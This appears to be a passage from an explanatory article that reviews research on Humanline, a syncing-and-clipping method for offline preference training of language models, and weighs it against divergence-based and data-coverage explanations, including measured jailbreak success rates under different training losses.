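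### From distorted probabilities to the clip

The second step connects the distortion to PPO's clip through rejection sampling, which imitates one distribution by randomly discarding samples from another. Let $q$ be a token's probability ratio and $M$ an upper limit on that ratio. The procedure draws a random number $B$ between 0 and 1 and discards the token if $q<MB$. Liu and colleagues show that, for long answers, human-like distortion corresponds to drawing $B$ from a Beta$(\gamma,1)$ distribution, so the procedure keeps a token with probability $(q/M)^\gamma$.

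They then add a mirror-image rule for high ratios and let both parameters of each Beta distribution vary. As both parameters grow without limit in the right proportion, $B$ converges to its mean. In that limit, the two rules discard every token whose ratio lies outside a fixed interval. Clipping removes the gradient of those same tokens, so it is a limiting case of this sampling scheme.

The table shows the share of tokens that the lower rule keeps when $M=4$.

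| Ratio $q$ | No distortion, $\gamma=1$ | Human median, $\gamma=0.61$ | Clip at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13% | 28% | 0% |
| 1 | 25% | 43% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 66% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The way people distort probabilities makes the rule gentler than ordinary rejection sampling, while clipping makes it abrupt. The limit that produces clipping also lies outside the human range, because its parameters grow without bound, whereas the human-like case has $\gamma\le1$ and a second parameter of exactly 1. The theorem therefore shows that the general scheme can include clipping, but not that clipping distorts probabilities as people do.

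### Two changes to training

Humanline makes two changes to a loss that has a reference model. The first is syncing, in which the trainer copies the policy into the reference model every $k$ steps, after computing the loss but before updating the policy. With $k=1$, the reference model is always one update behind. The second is early clipping, which limits every token's log-ratio to between −1.5 and 1.5 (a ratio of 0.22 to 4.48) before it enters the loss. Tokens outside this range still count toward the value of the loss but contribute no gradient.

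Liu and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to follow instructions with KTO, DPO and GRPO. The offline runs used a fixed dataset of about 10,000 pairs. In the online runs, the policy generated eight answers to each prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst for training. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2 in percent.

| Method | Offline | Offline with Humanline | Online |
|---|---|---|---|
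| KTO, length-adjusted | 17.4 | 22.2 | 22.5 |
| DPO, length-adjusted | 18.1 | 24.8 | 25.0 |
| GRPO, length-adjusted | 15.5 | 25.2 | 25.1 |
| KTO, unadjusted | 14.1 | 14.7 | 19.5 |
| DPO, unadjusted | 16.1 | 20.2 | 23.0 |
| GRPO, unadjusted | 12.6 | 18.1 | 18.8 |

On the length-adjusted measure, online training was 1.3 to 1.6 times as good as offline training, and Humanline closed the gap for all three methods. Without the adjustment, KTO with Humanline barely improved on offline KTO. Its answers were 19% shorter than those of online KTO, and the adjustment compensates for that. GRPO with Humanline trained over six times faster than online GRPO.

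Humanline roughly matched online training only when its training data was good enough. With DPO and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2, it scored 67.5% when trained on answers from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 66.5% for online training. When trained on answers from Llama 3 8B, it scored only 56.3%. Plain offline DPO scored about the same, 56.6%, when trained on the Gemma answers.

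For mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO. One version sampled new answers at every step, and another sampled 64 times as many answers every 64 steps. The second version did significantly worse without Humanline, but with it both versions reached an accuracy of 0.593 ± 0.019 on MATH500, a set of math problems. Given that uncertainty, the two could still differ by a few percentage points, but the second version sampled far less often.

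### Perception or optimization?

When Liu and colleagues removed the two changes one at a time, they found that syncing produced most of the gain. Without it, performance fell to the level of ordinary offline training. Early clipping, the change that the theory connects most closely to human perception of probability, contributed less but was still necessary to close the rest of the gap.

Syncing has a perceptual motivation too. As a model improves, people judge it by a higher standard, so the reference point should move. But syncing also changes the update weights, because with $k=1$ the log-ratios in the loss measure only the effect of the latest update. If that update raised a pair's margin by 1 nat, DPO's factor at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.475, close to its starting value of 0.5. With a fixed reference model, a pair whose margin has grown by 50 nats in total would have a factor of 0.007.

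Frequently syncing the reference model with the policy keeps most examples near the reference point, where every smooth value curve is close to a straight line. If updates are typically small, syncing, the change that helped most, makes the shape of the curve almost irrelevant. It also removes the tie to the starting model, so the policy can move further. Offline DPO may have done worse partly because its fixed reference model limited how far the policy could move. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence from the starting model would test this.

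The online baseline reloaded its reference model from the current policy after every 1,024 prompts, while the offline baseline never did. The gap between online and offline training could therefore come from the updated reference model as well as from the fresh answers.

Liu and colleagues tested another way of moving the reference model on offline data. Every 1,024 steps, they copied the policy after the update instead of before it, and the result was much worse than with Humanline. They conclude that how the reference model is synced matters. But this test changed the frequency of syncing as well as the order. At 32 pairs per step, one pass over 10,000 pairs takes about 313 steps, so with an interval of 1,024 steps the model would never sync. If the interval was really 1,024 examples, the schedule matched the online baseline's, and the poor result would suggest that fresh answers also matter.

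Two other results weaken the perceptual account. Random sampling with Beta distributions can imitate human distortion more closely than a fixed interval, yet it performed no better and was less stable. Changing the interval's limits also made little difference. Across five choices of interval, length-adjusted win rates stayed between 22.6% and 24.8%, with standard errors of about 1.3 points.

The mathematics result is also easier to explain as an effect of optimization. After dozens of updates on old answers, many tokens' ratios in GRPO lie outside the clipping interval, and those tokens can lose their gradients. Syncing every 12 to 24 steps resets the ratios, so the tokens affect training again. Syncing at every step made training collapse in this setting, but a perceptual theory does not obviously explain why people's standards should move more slowly for mathematics. Liu and colleagues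 suggest that human perception may still be relevant because models reason in language, but the answers were scored by a program rather than by people.

The experiments measured how well models performed, not how people perceive probabilities. A magazine article from Chicago Booth, the business school at Ethayarajh's university, nevertheless describes the research as evidence that online training distorts probabilities just as people do. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that prospect theory may not apply to generated text, and consider it infeasible to measure such biases over so many possible outputs.

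### Explanations without human perception

Liu and colleagues cite earlier explanations for the advantage of online training, drawn from reinforcement learning theory, and regard them as compatible with their own. Song and others attribute the advantage to data coverage. A fixed dataset provides no feedback on answers it doesn't contain, so if training a model to prefer "No" over "Never" also makes "Yes" more likely, nothing corrects the mistake. A model that trains on its own samples soon produces "Yes" and is penalized for it. Other proposed explanations are that online training improves a model's ability to write good answers rather than its ability to tell good answers from bad ones, or that it simplifies the search for a good policy.

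If coverage were the only reason for the gap, changing the weights on offline data could not close it. Humanline's results on instruction-following therefore count against the strictest version of this explanation, but they fit a weaker version well. Liu and colleagues found that Humanline worked significantly worse on the quarter of the data that was least likely under the starting model. So offline data were good enough when they resembled what the model might have written, which an explanation based on coverage or on-policy sampling would also predict.

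Haldar and colleagues explain feedback training without a model of a human judge. In their account, the losses estimate how far apart the distributions of good and bad answers are. KTO's loss estimates total variation distance, and BCO's estimates Jensen-Shannon divergence. DPO's loss does not match a known divergence, and in simulations it was the first to stop responding as two distributions moved apart. The theory therefore predicts that BCO will separate good answers from bad ones more sharply than KTO or DPO.

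They also built a new loss, KLDO, from the KL divergence. With $r$ as the scaled implied reward, it is

$$L=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{good}}[r]+\log\mathbb{E}_{\text{bad}}[e^{r}]$$

KLDO gives every good answer the same weight, however much training has already raised its reward, so it has no diminishing sensitivity for gains. Bad answers share a fixed total weight in proportion to $e^r$, where $r$ is the answer's reward. If two bad answers have rewards of 0 and −2, their weights are 1.76 and 0.24, so the penalty falls mainly on the one that is still likely.

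Haldar and colleagues trained five models to answer safe prompts and refuse harmful ones, then measured the percentage of adversarial prompts that succeeded. Lower percentages are better.

| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.2 | 13.3 | 4.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.2 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 8.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7 | 40.4 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
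| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

BCO beat KTO and DPO on all five models, as the theory predicts, and KLDO beat KTO on four. Human-like diminishing sensitivity is evidently not necessary for good results on this task. The order was less clear for general helpfulness, where KTO had a higher win rate against KLDO's answers than BCO did on three of the five models.

The divergence account also has limits, because it describes the lowest loss that a fully flexible model could reach, and real training stops before that. Haldar and colleagues designed it to explain why trained models represent safe and harmful prompts differently. Across their models and methods, this separation accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the logarithm of the attack success rate (a correlation of −0.44). The training data also mattered. For Llama 3.2 1B trained with KTO, switching from ordinary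 preference pairs to pairs of helpful answers and refusals cut the attack success rate from 32% to 13% without any change to the loss.

A direct test of the human explanation would have to measure how people value better and worse answers. Researchers could estimate this for a group of raters, train one model with a curve that matches the estimate and another with a curve that doesn't, and tune both equally well. If the resemblance matters, those raters should prefer the first model, while a program that checks math answers should score both about the same.
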